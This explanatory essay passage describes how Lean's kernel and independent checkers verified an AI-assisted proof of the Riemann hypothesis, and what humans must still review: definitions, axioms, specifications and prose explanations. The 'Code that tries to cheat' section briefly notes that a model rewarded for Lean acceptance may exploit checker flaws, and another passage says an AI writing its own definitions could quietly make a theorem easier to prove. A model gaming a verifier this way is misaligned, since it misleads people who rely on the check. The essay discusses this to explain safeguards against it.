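Lean divides the work between two programs, an elaborator and a kernel. The elaborator is large, and users can add to it. It expands what a person or a model has written, including any shortcuts, into a complete proof in a very basic logical language. The kernel is small and checks this expanded proof step by step, so a bug in the elaborator can't by itself get a false theorem accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users in *Lean* that they "only need to trust the small kernel".

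A simple theorem shows what the kernel does. Suppose we want to prove that every multiple of 4 is even. In exact terms, if n = 4 × k for some whole number k, then there is a whole number m for which n = 2 × m. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any whole numbers n and k with n = 4 × k.
2. Propose 2 × k as the value of m.
3. Show that 4 × k = 2 × (2 × k), using a known theorem of arithmetic.

The kernel checks that 2 × k is a whole number, that the theorem of arithmetic applies to exactly these expressions, and that the last step gives the stated conclusion. If the author had proposed 3 × k, the proof would need 4 × k = 2 × (3 × k), which is false unless k is 0. The kernel would reject the proof, however convincing the surrounding explanation was. It would also reject a wrong sign like the one in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

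No step of the check requires judgement, so a longer proof only needs more computing time. Compiling Alpöge's files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. One independent kernel then checked the expanded proof in about 28 minutes.

### What people still have to check

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as verified in Lean:

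- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Whether the code compiles is easy to test, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's. The other questions take more care.

#### The statement and its definitions

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. In May 2025, Mauro González announced in *MENTA v6* a Lean proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. He noted that it contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean. One of the first replies pointed to a line of code labeled as a "stub", or placeholder, for the zeta function. A proof about a placeholder does not establish anything about the real function, even if every step is valid.

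Alpöge didn't write his own statement. He used one that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. In ordinary notation it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must return something for every input. Mathlib therefore assigns a value there that has no mathematical significance, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes it. A reader has to know such conventions to be sure that a formal statement matches the familiar one.

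This statement also relies on the definition of ζ, which relies on further definitions. Experts had examined Mathlib's versions of these definitions before anyone had a proof to defend. Sutherland also tested them by using Alpöge's theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If a definition had been wrong, one of those proofs would probably have failed.

For newer mathematics, experts may have to write the definitions first. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean's users to verify one of his theorems. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, Buzzard recalled that they formalised the main argument, about eight pages, in six months. The remaining ten lines, which connected that argument to Scholze's statement about more advanced objects, took over a year. Buzzard also wrote that he had always opposed trusting AI to formalise definitions.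 If a model writes both the definitions and the proof, a mistake in the definitions could make the theorem easier to prove without causing an error message.

#### The axioms

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that it assumes without proof. If someone adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept.

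On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of his result to a wider family of zeta functions. Its code compiles, but it assumes three theorems from the mathematical literature as extra axioms. Someone still has to check that these axioms match the published theorems, so Root.cz doesn't consider the extension fully confirmed.

#### Code that tries to cheat

Someone could also submit code that displays the right theorem while proving something else. In another discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled a proposal for an automatic system to certify Lean proofs. Other users immediately found several ways to cheat it. This is a particular problem for machine-written proofs, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof may find the same tricks.

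Two measures guard against such tricks. A program called a comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted copy. The checkers also work from an export, a list of the proof's logical steps that can't run code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both measures on Alpöge's proof.

#### The checker

Kernels have had bugs too, so programmers have written several in different languages. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and hosts a site where anyone can submit their own. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

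All the kernels that finished checking Alpöge's proof accepted it. One kernel at first reached its limit on computing steps on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of the kernels that checked it have unnoticed bugs. That is true of the reasoning, but every kernel would have accepted a mistake in the definition of the zeta function.

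People must therefore examine a few lines of definitions, a short list of axioms and some small programs that they can reuse for every later proof. This is a much better use of expert time than reading 17 million lines, and the amount they must examine doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

### A theorem without an explanation

Mathematicians can use a verified theorem without reading its proof. Many results in number theory assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers an important version of that hypothesis, so results that need only this version no longer depend on an assumption. Mathematicians can also build directly on verified code. One used a formal proof from OpenAI's October release to prove theorems about class numbers, which measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems.

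But mathematicians also read proofs to learn why something is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of values its supporters want to preserve, describes proofs as giving both the highest degree of certainty and understanding. Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates of the University of Bath says that a valid proof may not show how to use its methods elsewhere. He argues that reviewers should assess whether a result deepens understanding, which proof assistants do not measure.

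Some of the difficulty came from the way the proof was written. Only one of its files contained comments. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools for it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions that Claude had written. One had about 300,000 lines and included explanatory notes, and the other had about 76,000 lines. Both prove the same main theorems and passed the independent checkers.

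Lean's kernel rejects a shortened proof if it is missing a necessary step, so the team could cut the proof aggressively without risking its correctness. By contrast, when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that people can check, the model became less accurate. But Lean can't measure whether a shorter proof is clearer, and when the new versions appeared, no mathematician had read either of them in full.

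Explanations in ordinary language are further from the verified code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page account that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The account was still incomplete in late November. Others produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also largely with AI. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the central argument.

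Lean doesn't check any of this prose, so an explanation can misdescribe a correct proof. A reader who relies on the explanation has the same problem as anyone else judging a fluent text on a difficult subject. Alpöge warned in his own note that some of his descriptions, which he based on a summary by Claude, "might make zero sense".

Lean also does not check an author's other claims. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. He said on 23 November that the figure was a joke, but MeteoWeb still reported it as fact in December.

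### Tasks without a formal statement

Lean can replace a human reader because a theorem has an exact statement and fixed rules determine whether a proof establishes it. Most work that people judge has neither, so Lean could not check a summary, a piece of legal advice, or the claim that an AI system isn't scheming.

The methods behind the proof could widen the gap between what models do well and what people can judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, models will improve fastest on tasks that don't need human raters. According to Understanding AI, it is equally possible that this ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

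Programs are an intermediate case, because programmers can write an exact specification for some of them and prove that the code meets it. But the specification can be wrong. Suppose the participant who accepted an insecure check in Perry and colleagues' folder task had written "the path must begin with /safedir" as the specification. A proof assistant would have certified the insecure program.

Writing the specification often takes the same expertise as judging the work. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions that French researchers have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A proof can show that such a program follows a formal version of the rules in every case, but someone who knows the law still has to decide whether the formal version matches it.
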